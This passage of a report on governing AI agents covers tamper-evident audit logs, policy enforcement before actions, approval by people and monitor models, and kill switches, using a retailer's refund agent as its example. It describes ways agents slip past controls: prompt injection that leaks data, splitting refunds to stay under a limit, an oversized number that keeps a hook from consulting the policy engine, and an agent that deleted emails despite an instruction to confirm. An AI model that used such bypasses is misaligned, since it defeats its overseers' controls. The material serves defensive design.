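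An outside witness closes that gap by keeping or countersigning the final hash. Suppose the retailer sends its auditor the latest hash, called a checkpoint, every midnight. If the retailer later changes or removes an entry made before a checkpoint, its chain will no longer lead to the hash the auditor holds. The retailer can still rewrite entries made since the last checkpoint. At 40 refunds an hour, that exposes up to 960 refunds with a nightly checkpoint and up to 40 with an hourly one.

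With private checkpoints, the retailer could also keep two chains and send the hash of one to its auditor and the hash of the other to its bank. Security engineers call this equivocation. The auditor and the bank would each find their own copy consistent. If the retailer has to publish a single hash where both can see it, they can check that they have the same chain.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets a general standard for logs of this kind. It defines how a party can sign statements and make them open to inspection. The log returns a receipt, so the party cannot later deny that the record existed. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts the standard to AI agents by having the company that operates the agent issue the records and an independent custodian run the log. *The Agent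 Record* (1F916 Protocol Project, 2026) instead proposes agent logs that witnesses countersign.

None of this works retroactively. If the retailer starts signing in June, the signatures protect the log from June onwards. Someone may already have changed the entries from March, and signing them in June would only preserve the changed version.

### Proving one entry among a million

If an auditor wants to check only the refund in entry 2, a retailer using a simple hash chain has to hand over every later entry, including other customers' data, to show that entry 2 leads to the published final hash. With a Merkle tree, the retailer doesn't have to hand over those entries.

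In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the software first hashes each entry. It then hashes A's and B's hashes together to get AB, and C's and D's to get CD. Finally, it hashes AB and CD together to get the root, which the retailer publishes. To prove that C is in the log, the retailer gives the auditor entry C, the hash of D and the hash AB. The auditor hashes C, hashes the result with D's hash to get CD, hashes AB and CD together, and checks that the result matches the published root. The auditor never sees the contents of A, B or D.

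With four entries, a proof takes two extra hashes because there are two levels of pairing. Each further level doubles the number of entries and adds one hash to the proof. Twenty levels cover 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries, so proving one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The refund agent would need almost three years to issue a million refunds.

A similar short proof can show that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged, so a witness can check each new checkpoint without rereading the log. Stone's draft includes an optional Merkle tree, but it covers the web pages an agent has visited, not the agent's actions.

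### False records from the start

Every method so far protects an entry after someone has written it. Stone acknowledges that an agent that controls its own logging could invent actions and still build a valid chain. The auditor therefore also needs evidence of how the entry was created.

A record's value as proof depends partly on when it was written. A log written after a payment can't show that any check took place beforehand. In the August revision, Sharif therefore asks for two records of each important action in systems that EU law classes as high-risk, one with the authorisation before the action and one with the result afterwards. But the recorder itself labels each record "before" or "after", and could write both at the end of the day. To make the labels checkable, an outside timestamping service signs each record's hash together with the time, and the auditor compares that time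 with the bank's time for the payment.

Hardware attestation provides evidence of which program made the record. When a server with a suitable chip starts a program, the chip hashes the code and signs the hash with a key protected inside the hardware. The auditor compares this hash with that of a reviewed version. A match shows that the reviewed program was running, and that the retailer had not swapped in one that leaves out refunds above $200. A provider could use the same method to show which model was answering, which would expose the silent updates that ordinary traces miss. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) treats attestation as an optional layer for when the auditor needs evidence that strong.

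Attestation slows a system only slightly. Tests of language models on Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024 and 2025 mostly found that protected mode slowed them by less than 10%. Reviewing the program and publishing a new hash after every update is a bigger burden. The auditor must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers with physical access to the machine have extracted keys from several such chips, and a company that runs its own servers has that access.

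A zero-knowledge proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. Inference is the computation that turns a model's input into its output. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Like a hash, the commitment fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the provider can then supply a mathematical proof that this model produced this output from this input, without revealing the weights.

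These proofs take much more computation, because the prover has to account for every step of the model's arithmetic. In 2024 the research system zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The refund agent makes about three model calls per refund, or 120 an hour. At 15 minutes each, proving them all would take 30 machines running zkLLM nonstop. Newer systems may be much faster. A company could also have the provider commit to all its answers, then prove only a random sample chosen by the auditor.

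Such a proof would be of limited use to the retailer's auditor even if it cost nothing. It can show that a particular model produced the words "approve the refund", but not whether an employee agreed, which is what the auditor wants to know.

### What happens outside the record

An intact chain shows that nobody has removed an entry since the last checkpoint, but not that every action was logged. For example, the marketing department's unlisted agent might use its borrowed key to issue refunds without writing any entries.

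The best remedy is a second set of records that the retailer does not control. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each party keep its own records. The user's software records what the user asked for, the agent records what it did, and the outside service records what it carried out, with a shared identifier linking the three. In one of their examples, a traveller asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The request has passed through three companies' agents, and without linked records the traveller can't find out which one went wrong. They also say that an agent's record of its own actions may be useful to its owner but cannot on its own stop that owner from later denying what happened.

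For the retailer, the payment provider has a record to compare, because the money leaves the company through it. But when an assistant reads a confidential salary file inside the company, no outsider has such a record.

The entries may also accurately record false information. If a customer sends a faked photo of a broken lamp and the agent accepts it, the chain preserves a record of that decision. A log can also prove that every refund stayed within the limit, even if the limit was badly chosen.

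### When the log is missing

Sometimes the auditor has no usable log. A company may have copied an agent's output into a report or support ticket without recording which agent wrote it, or several suppliers may each hold part of the trace. Nian and colleagues describe a method for identifying which agent wrote each part of a text. The method gives each agent's word choices a slight statistical bias, set by a secret key. Readers can't notice the bias, but an auditor with the keys can test which agent's bias best fits each passage.

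In trials with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, it identified the right agent only about 22% to 24% of the time, compared with about 4% at most for other methods. The method's developers reported these figures, and even 82% to 87% accuracy would be weak evidence for blaming a particular agent.

Someone also has to build the bias into the models before they write anything, which a retailer that rents a hosted model usually can't do. The auditor recovers only who wrote a text, which doesn't help with an approval that nobody wrote down. Nian and colleagues accept that recovery can't check rules or repair altered records. They suggest that makers of agents publish answers to six questions, one for each of the five conditions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. For their own logging tool,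 the answer to the sixth is that it has no built-in recovery.

### Are ordinary logs good enough?

Many companies will doubt that they need any of this, because auditors have long accepted ordinary logs with restricted access. Auditors check who has permission to change the log, test whether those restrictions worked throughout the period, and compare a sample of entries with bank statements. Forgetting to record an approver is also probably much more common than forging a log. On this view, the retailer should spend its money on recording the right fields rather than on cryptography.

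Most of these checks rely on the party under audit. The retailer supplies the list of permissions, and its administrators can often give themselves access. The bank statement is independent, but it shows only that $350 went out, and the dispute is about the approval. The company's records are hardest to trust after a loss or during a lawsuit, when it has the most to gain from changing them. A customer or an insurer is in a weaker position than an auditor, because they may receive only a file, with no right to inspect the systems behind it.

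The objection is right about priorities, because a signed log without the approver's name is worse evidence than an ordinary log with it. But once a log has the necessary fields, a hash chain with outside checkpoints is well worth adding. Sending one hash a night takes almost no resources, and in Nian and colleagues' own tests, checking and recording each tool call added only milliseconds. The chain also lets an honest retailer prove that it did not edit the log. Even so, only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues compared protect their records in any such way.

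The objection is much stronger against proofs of inference, at least for a refund agent, because they take a lot of computation and establish something the auditor is unlikely to ask about. Attestation is somewhere in between. It makes sense when an outsider has a specific reason to doubt which program or model was running.

### The status of the draft formats

There is no agreed standard yet for an AI agent's audit trail. Stone and Sharif both point out that legal requirements to keep logs don't prescribe a format, and each proposes one in an individual Internet-Draft. Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months and carry a standard notice that they should be cited only as work in progress. Sharif's draft gives "Standards Track" as its intended status, but the tracker page for its first version lists it as an individual draft outside the IETF's publication process.

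The table shows where the main documents stood on 5 December 2026.

| Document | Date of version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AIVS (Stone) | September 2026 | Individual draft, expires 8 March 2027 |
| Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | 19 August 2026 | Individual draft, expires 19 February 2027 |
| Auditing architecture (Kühlewind and Birkholz) | 7 September 2026 | Individual draft, expires 11 March 2027 |
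| General architecture for signed statements (Birkholz and colleagues) | June 2026 | Proposed Standard, not specific to AI |

Interest is high, but the proposals are scattered. In late November, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the page of the group behind the general architecture, listed 39 related documents separately from those the group had adopted. Fifteen of the 39 have "agent" in the title, and one of those fifteen is a notice that its author has stopped work.

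In May, Kühlewind (2026) tried to bring this work together by asking the IETF, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, for a session to set up a working group on auditing agents. Kühlewind argued that existing logs and authorisation systems each capture part of what an agent does but offer no common way to connect a user's intent with the resulting actions across companies. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Kühlewind and Birkholz issued the current version of their architecture two months later.

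The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, also has an *Agentic Integrity Verification Specification Community Group*, which Stone co-chairs. The group uses AIVS as a starting point for discussion, without committing to a particular outcome. W3C community groups do not issue official standards.

A retailer can adopt one of these formats now, but it should expect changes. Sharif's first version, in March, did not require anyone to record a decision before the action. Stone has already changed how AIVS computes its hashes, so a verifier must check which version produced a log before testing it. The retailer should keep the matching specification and verification software for as long as it keeps the logs.

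## How is an action checked before it takes effect?

An audit trail can show that an AI agent issued an improper refund, but only after the retailer has lost the money. To prevent the loss, an enforcement point has to check the agent's tool call before the call reaches the payment system.

### One refund from proposal to payment

Suppose a $340 lamp arrives broken, and the refund agent, which may pay up to $200 by itself, proposes to refund the full price. A complete check has five steps:

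1. The enforcement point receives the tool call and makes the agent wait.
2. It establishes which agent is calling.
3. It sends the agent's identity, the tool, the order number and the amount to a policy engine, a program that evaluates the retailer's rules.
4. The engine returns "allow", "block" or "hold". For $340 the result is "hold", so a supervisor receives the request and approves or refuses it.
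5. The enforcement point records the decision. If the refund may go ahead, it then passes the call to the payment system.

In step 2, the proof of identity should come from the connection itself, for example from a credential the platform issued to that agent. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that if the software instead reads a name from the agent's message, the agent can choose its own identity.

The supervisor's approval should cover only this refund and work only once. Otherwise the agent could use it to pay the $340 twice, or to refund a different order. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes Shaw's own control layer, Oathpost, which uses up an approval when it allows the call.

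Oathpost also writes its record before it returns a decision. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), a paper on the same system, lists what each record holds: the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version, and an identifier that matches the record to the request. Without the policy version, an unapproved $340 refund would look compliant if the retailer later raised its limit to $400.

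### The refund rule as a policy

A policy language lets the retailer keep its rules outside the agent, so it can change the limit without touching the agent's code. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a commercial version of this in March. Amazon's cloud business runs a gateway between agents and their tools, and the gateway checks each request against rules in a language called Cedar. With simplified names, the $200 limit in Cedar looks like this:

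```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"payments"
)
when { context.input.amount <= 200 };
```

The lines in brackets name the agent, the tool and the gateway, and the condition reads the amount from the tool call. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so this one rule is enough to block the $340 refund. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* adds that a matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule. If the retailer forbids refunds to a card that didn't pay for the order, no later "permit" rule can allow them.

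Small mistakes in a policy can have large effects. An example in the same AWS guide is meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but it tests for amounts below 500 and would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A misspelt tool name in a permit rule would block every refund, and customers would soon complain, but the same mistake in a forbid rule could go unnoticed for months because the rule would block nothing. AWS guards against misspellings by checking each rule against a schema generated from the tools' descriptions. A rule with a valid tool name and the wrong limit would still pass that check.

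Cedar can only allow or deny, and it judges one request at a time (InfoQ, 2026), so it cannot express "wait for a supervisor". AWS has added a second language, Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier events. In AWS's example, an agent may sell shares only if a matching approval came within the previous hour. With a similar rule for refunds above $200, the gateway would refuse the $340 refund until the supervisor approved it. The agent would then try again.

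### Where the check can sit

The retailer could put its $200 rule in several places, and each leaves different gaps.

| Place | What it can do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Make a violation less likely | Any refund the model proposes despite the instruction |
| Agent's own code | Check the details of each call that uses the built-in tool function | Calls from code that the agent writes itself |
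| Gateway | Check the tool and the amount | Calls that take another route to the payment system |
| Identity system | Limit which accounts and tools the agent can use | The amount, and who gave the agent its task |
| Network | Limit which servers the agent can reach | Which payments it makes on a permitted server |

An instruction in a prompt doesn't enforce anything, because nothing stops the agent from acting against it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes prompting as changing only how likely the model is to propose each action. Suppose an instruction sets a limit and fails for 1 in 1,000 requests above it. A customer who can try 1,000 independent wordings then has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.999^1000). The OpenClaw agent that deleted a Meta director's emails did so despite an instruction to confirm before acting.

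A check in the agent's own code stops calls, but the team that maintains the agent can change the check in the same update as the agent. An agent that can write and run programs may also bypass it. A gateway is separate from the agent, but Oswal and Cadeddu criticise ordinary gateways for permitting or denying a whole route when the question is how much money the agent may move. AWS's gateway avoids this problem by reading the amount. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents on shared servers, likewise has the gateway check a call's details because a list of permitted tools is not enough.

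Even a gateway checks only the traffic that it receives and that its rules cover. AWS's gateway connects agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, policies apply only to MCP tools. The gateway always allows agents to read MCP "resources", the documents and data that a server offers. If a retailer offered customer files as resources, no policy would check whether an agent may read them.

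The payment system is the best place to enforce a simple limit, because every refund goes through it, including those the marketing department's agent makes with its borrowed key. But the payment system has no record of the conversation, so rules that depend on what the agent did earlier need a check closer to the agent.

A company that uses several enforcement points expects one policy to have the same effect at all of them. Shaw tested this by sending the same cases through four: the agent's code, an MCP gateway, a network proxy and a hook (a check that a coding agent runs before each tool call). Apart from one serious defect, every point made the same decision as the agent's code on the cases it could handle. The hook could not handle 1,188 of the 1,540 cases. The test set-up accounted for 857 of those, which leaves 331, about a fifth of the total. A rule about a request's destination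 also has no effect in the agent's code if the check there never receives the destination. Shaw tested only Oathpost, with artificial requests.

### Least privilege and purpose binding

A company can also limit what an agent can request by giving it only the permissions its task requires, a practice called least privilege. The refund agent needs to read orders and send refunds, but not to change prices or export the customer list. Without permission to export the list, it cannot do so even if a customer persuades it to try. Credentials in Oswal and Cadeddu's system also expire within minutes, so a stolen one soon becomes useless.

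Purpose binding uses technical limits to confine an agent to the tasks and data that the company authorised. The refund agent needs customers' delivery addresses, but access to all of them would also let it compile a mailing list. To prevent that, the retailer could give the agent a new credential for each conversation, valid only for the order under discussion.

Kaptein and colleagues propose that companies register each agent with its purpose, its owner and a hash of its definition. The engine would then refuse to run an agent if its purpose is missing or if someone has changed the agent since registration. But the purpose check only tests whether the purpose field is filled in, so an agent registered to "handle refunds" would pass and could still compile the mailing list.

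### When every step is permitted

Some violations consist entirely of permitted steps. Suppose a message to the refund agent contains hidden instructions to look up another customer's order and email the delivery address to an outside account. The agent has permission to read orders and send email because its work requires both. A system that checks each step separately will therefore allow the agent to send the address.

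Kaptein and colleagues describe a policy that can catch this as a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, P is its path (the steps it has completed), s\* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a store of facts about all the company's agents. The function returns the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can repeat the decision later. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns 0 or 1. A prompt is not a case of the function, because it doesn't evaluate anything.

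One of their example policies is designed to prevent leaks. Whenever an agent reads data, the engine notes how sensitive the data is. If the agent then proposes to send something outside the company, the policy returns the highest sensitivity so far divided by the maximum on the scale. Suppose an address rates 3 out of 4:

| Step | Access control | Path policy |
|---|---|---|
| Read another customer's address | 0 | 0 |
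| Email an outside account | 0 | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |

If the retailer blocks anything above 0.5, the email does not go out. The same email without the earlier read would score 0. The engine can keep the highest sensitivity as a single number, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path at each step.

This rule is too broad for customer service, because the refund agent reads an address and then emails the customer in almost every conversation, and each of those emails would also score 0.75. The retailer needs a narrower rule, such as allowing an email only to the customer whose order the agent has read. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives another option, which is to block an agent that has opened one customer's records from opening another's in the same session.

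Path policies can also add up the refunds on each order to catch an agent that splits a refund to stay under the limit. If the customer opens two conversations, though, each path contains only one refund, so the total has to be kept in the shared store. This matters for AWS's time-based rules, which work within a session. The company's software has to supply the session identifier, and two conversations with different identifiers would probably have separate histories.

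Combining many policies might also lead the engine to stop an action that no single policy rates as risky. Kaptein and colleagues calculate the probability that an action violates at least one policy as 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, with one factor for each policy. If ten policies each return 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The formula also assumes that violations are independent, but several policies may react to the same harmless email.

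The framework is a proposal without experiments. Kyvvu, which two of the researchers list as their employer, is building an engine based on it. The engine's scores are severity ratings that nobody has yet compared with actual violation rates, so a threshold such as 0.5 is still a guess.

### The five-plane architecture

Tallam starts from the same problem and proposes making one decision with all the context, which the company's existing security systems then carry out. A "reasoning plane" makes the decision from the agent's plan, the session so far, and the chain of people and agents who delegated the task. Four other planes enforce it. For a refund, the network plane would allow a connection only to the payment system, the identity plane would issue a short-lived credential, the endpoint plane would check the machine that runs the agent, and the data plane would limit which orders the agent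 can retrieve.

Authority cannot grow when a task is delegated. If a support employee who is not allowed to change prices hands a task to an agent, the agent cannot change prices during that task, even if its own account has permission to.

Besides allowing or blocking an action, the reasoning plane can pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it until a condition holds, or roll back earlier steps. In principle it can intervene at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the record is sealed, but the tool call is the only point that all agent software exposes, and few systems expose the plan. Tallam considers the reliance on agent software to expose these points the design's most consequential dependency.

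In one of Tallam's examples, a support agent avoids the approval limit by issuing several small credits. Tallam proposes attaching the approval requirement to the ability to pay out money, whichever tool the agent uses. An agent could then no longer avoid approval by switching from refunds to store credit. Taken literally, the proposal would also send even an $85 refund to a supervisor, so a retailer that wants to keep its $200 threshold would still need a running total of payouts.

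Tallam tested the decision-making core on 5,000 random chains of delegation. The core calculated the correct permissions every time and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the delegator lacked. With 32 policy clauses, a decision took 5 to 15 microseconds on average. The test program simulated the agent and all four enforcement planes, so the results show that the core follows its specification, but not how well the architecture would protect a real company.

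### How often the checks are wrong

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source firewall for tool calls. The firewall extracts all the text from a call's details, searches it for 22 suspicious patterns, and then applies the company's policies. It holds high-risk calls for a person, who has five minutes to respond. In tests, it blocked all 48 attacks, wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

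A perfect score on 48 attacks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to about 6%, because a firewall that missed 6% of attacks would still catch all 48 about 5% of the time (0.94^48). At that miss rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Even this calculation assumes that the 48 are a random sample of the attacks a company will face, but Yuan and colleagues chose them from known techniques, in much the same categories as the firewall's patterns, and acknowledge that the firewall may miss new variants.

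Reviewing the false alarms would take a lot of staff time at scale. At a rate of 1.2%, a company with 100,000 harmless tool calls a day would have 1,200 wrongly stopped. If a person spent two minutes on each, that would take 40 hours a day. The refund agent makes about 1,920 tool calls a day, two for each refund, and would have about 23 wrongly stopped. Only 500 calls were tested, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. It would also vary between agents. All six false alarms were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, so an agent that writes no such queries might have very few.

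False alarms also add up over a task. If an agent makes five calls and each has a 1.2% chance of a false alarm, about 6% of its tasks will have at least one. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar rate for Agent-Sentry, a system that compares an agent's actions with its past behavior. Agent-Sentry stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful attacks in two benchmarks and interfered with 4.9% of harmless runs.

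Delay is a much smaller problem. In Shaw's tests on one laptop, median decision times ranged from 39.5 milliseconds in the agent's code to 91.8 milliseconds at the MCP gateway. These are thousands of times longer than Tallam's, probably because Tallam timed only the decision. Oathpost also has to send the request, evaluate it with two separate engines and store a record. Yuan and colleagues put a typical model call at 1 to 30 seconds, so customers would hardly notice any of these delays.

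Stricter designs can make an agent less capable. Tallam cites CaMeL, which tracks where data comes from and keeps untrusted data from reaching places it shouldn't. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended one.

### Approval by people and by models

Holding an action for a person to review works only if the person examines it. Kaptein and colleagues point out that reviewers may face too many requests, or may see only the last of several steps that together amount to a violation. The retailer controls the number of requests through its refund limit. If 5% of the agent's 960 daily refunds exceed $200, a supervisor has 48 to review. If a lower limit sends 600 a day for review, two minutes on each would take 20 hours, too much for one supervisor.

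Coding agents provide the best evidence of how people handle many approval requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most were probably for safe commands, so the figure alone does not prove that users were careless.

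In a more direct test, a research company had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and, in each session, replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a supervisor responsible for a refund budget may do better.

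In auto mode, Anthropic's alternative, a second model reviews each action. Auto mode has been the default for individual and team plans since August 2026. The reviewer blocked 89.0% of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6% and still let 110 through. This comparison does not measure how many safe commands the reviewer blocks.

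Anthropic also commissioned a test of attacks hidden in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without the reviewer, so the test could show little about the reviewer's effect. The test is more informative about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Its Auto-review mode reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, and Anthropic has an interest in the comparison.

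A model reviewer is useful where nobody can write an exact rule, such as for judging whether a command would destroy something important, but it would be a poor choice for enforcing an exact rule such as the $200 limit. Anthropic combines model review with exact rules. It has a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

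Asking people to review fewer, larger decisions may also help. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of the rejected plans were probably turned down over taste rather than danger, but the higher rate suggests people read them.

### When the check itself fails

A company also has to decide what happens when the policy engine is unavailable. A system that fails closed refuses every action until the engine returns, while one that fails open lets actions proceed unchecked. If the refund agent's engine goes down for half an hour, failing closed delays about 20 refunds. If the system fails open, those refunds go out on time, but without the $200 limit, so a refund could be for any amount.

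Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed, or blocking actions when the control layer is down, the only acceptable default where regulation requires the controls to work. Oswal and Cadeddu's system fails closed, and they acknowledge that any outage of the control layer therefore also stops the agents. Oathpost fails open by default, letting actions proceed and raising an alert. A company using Oathpost could therefore switch on enforcement and still have no protection during an outage, unless it also changes that setting.

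An attacker may be able to cause the failure. Shaw found that Oathpost's hook could not process whole numbers of 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) or more, so an agent could keep it from consulting the policy engine by including just one such number in a call. Where the system failed open, the hook did not stop the call and only increased a counter of missing evidence. Where it failed closed, the hook refused the call but left no record of a decision. Handwritten tests had missed the defect, and only 5 of 1,360 computer-generated cases exposed it.

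The retailer can choose a different setting for each kind of action, but letting the agent read orders during an outage can be risky even though no money moves. The engine would not record those reads, so if the agent later emailed a customer's address to an outsider, the path policy would return 0. Until the engine is back, it is safer to limit the agent to work that involves neither money nor customer data, such as explaining the returns policy.

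## How is a running system stopped, and what must then be undone?

A control layer that fails closed stops an agent when the layer breaks down. A company must also be able to stop an agent deliberately when it is doing harm even though every control is working. Suppose fraudsters discover on a Friday night that the refund agent accepts a particular faked photo of a broken lamp. Each refund is below $200, so every check passes, and the employee on duty has to stop the agent.

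### The parts of a kill switch

A kill switch is a prepared way to stop an AI system and cut off its access. A complete stop has six parts, and any one of them leaves a gap if the retailer does nothing else.

| Part | Effect on the refund agent | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| End the session | Closes the conversations in progress | New conversations start |
| Revoke credentials | Removes its access to the payment system | Refunds already accepted go out |
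| Cancel queued and delegated work | Removes waiting refunds and stops any helper agents | The agent creates more |
| Isolate from the network | Cuts the agent's server off | Work on other companies' servers continues |
| Disable the model or feature | Prevents new conversations | Scheduled jobs finish |
| Switch to a fallback | Sends customers to employees | The agent keeps running in the background |

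OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. A credential may still be valid after a task is ended, and revoking it doesn't stop work already under way.

Combining several ways of stopping an agent may still not prevent all of its actions. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that gets confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's credential and sees its process exit. But a queue elsewhere has already accepted a message from the agent, and another worker later acts on it. For the retailer, that message could be a $180 refund waiting at the payment provider. In a handful of simulated runs, scheduled actions still took effect when the controller only cancelled the task or only stopped issuing new authority. They did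 not take effect when the receiving service also refused them.

Cancelling a task also often depends on the cooperation of the program running it. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls in common software for building agents and finds that only killing a process forces it to stop. Under MCP, a program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

The retailer also has to choose how much to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a Salesforce product that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest authority affected, but this works only if the company keeps authorities separate. If the refund agent and the marketing department's agent use the same payment key, revoking it stops both.

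If a company can't stop a system for only some users, it has to stop it for all of them. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access in stages by 1 July. A retailer whose agent ran on one of them would have needed its fallback the day the models were withdrawn, through no fault of its own.

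### Why revoked access can keep working

An agent usually gains access to a service with an access token, a signed digital pass with an expiry time. In a common design, the service checks the signature and expiry time itself, without confirming with the issuer that the token is still valid. The token therefore keeps working until it expires, even if an administrator disables the agent's account.

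Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a report of tests by the security firm ERNW, puts this gap at up to 90 minutes for Microsoft's identity service. In that time the refund agent could issue 60 more refunds, worth up to $12,000. Okta, another identity provider, tells administrators to disable three components to stop an agent, but existing tokens stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them.

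Shorter-lived tokens narrow the gap, but Microsoft tried them and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk. The service could instead check the token with the issuer at every request, but Microsoft considers this too expensive at its scale, according to Insinuator. That objection is weaker for a retailer that handles 40 refunds an hour.

With continuous revocation signals, when an administrator disables an account, the issuer sends a message to the services that accept its tokens, and those services reject the next request even if the token has not expired. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which sets identity standards, approved final specifications for these messages in September 2025. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response in its version but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes.

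ERNW's testers found support for these signals in only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services they could check. SharePoint and Teams usually cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. The testers measured each combination only three times, so the times are rough. They also found that an application has to request a revocable token, and that Microsoft's own applications often don't. Some revocable tokens last up to 28 hours, so access can continue for that long if no signal arrives.

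Those tests used people's accounts, but the feature covers less for software. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers identities that belong to programs only when they send requests to one service, Microsoft Graph. An outside payment provider can't join the scheme directly. The retailer would do better to block the agent at the retailer's own gateway, where a single "forbid" rule stops the next refund that passes through, whatever token comes with it.

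### How much an agent does before it stops

The number of actions an agent takes before a stop depends on its speed and on three delays:

exposure = actions per second × (seconds to detect + seconds to decide + seconds to cut off)

In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, the technology consultant Sultan Meghji warns of an agent that takes one bad action and then a thousand more in 20 seconds. At that rate, 50 actions a second, the agent would take 180,000 actions if the company needed an hour to stop it.

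The slowest of the three delays largely determines the exposure. If an employee detects the problem and decides to act within 20 seconds, but the agent's token remains valid for another hour, the exposure at 50 actions per second is 50 × 3,620 = 181,000 actions. The quick reaction barely reduces that number. Any work that another service has already accepted adds to this total.

The formula counts actions but doesn't measure the loss each one causes. A single command that deletes a customer database can do more harm than 180,000 small refunds. No kill switch is fast enough to prevent the first action, so checks made before the action runs must block it.

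Axios reports that when OpenAI's monitoring flags an agent, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default, because the activity is paused if responders can't decide. But an agent that takes 50 actions a second could still take 90,000 actions in those 30 minutes.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented case of runaway automation predates AI agents. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the failure in detail. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

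A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server no longer recognised when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. From 212 customer orders, the system made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. (American Banker gives the loss as $440 million.)

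Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a very large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to any control that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for this system.

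Staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect. They searched for the cause while the system kept trading, and tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. A rollback also changes a running system, and the engineers did this one before they understood the fault. Disconnecting first would have given them time to find it.

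### From throttle to full stop

Meghji argues that banks need graduated controls instead of a single red button: slow the system down, restrict what it can do, require human approval, and only then stop it. The retailer might set them up like this:

| Response | What changes | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | At most 10 refunds an hour | Payouts pass $4,000 in an hour |
| Restrict | Refunds of up to $50 only | Claims for one product triple in a day |
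| Require approval | An employee approves every refund | Two customers send the same photo |
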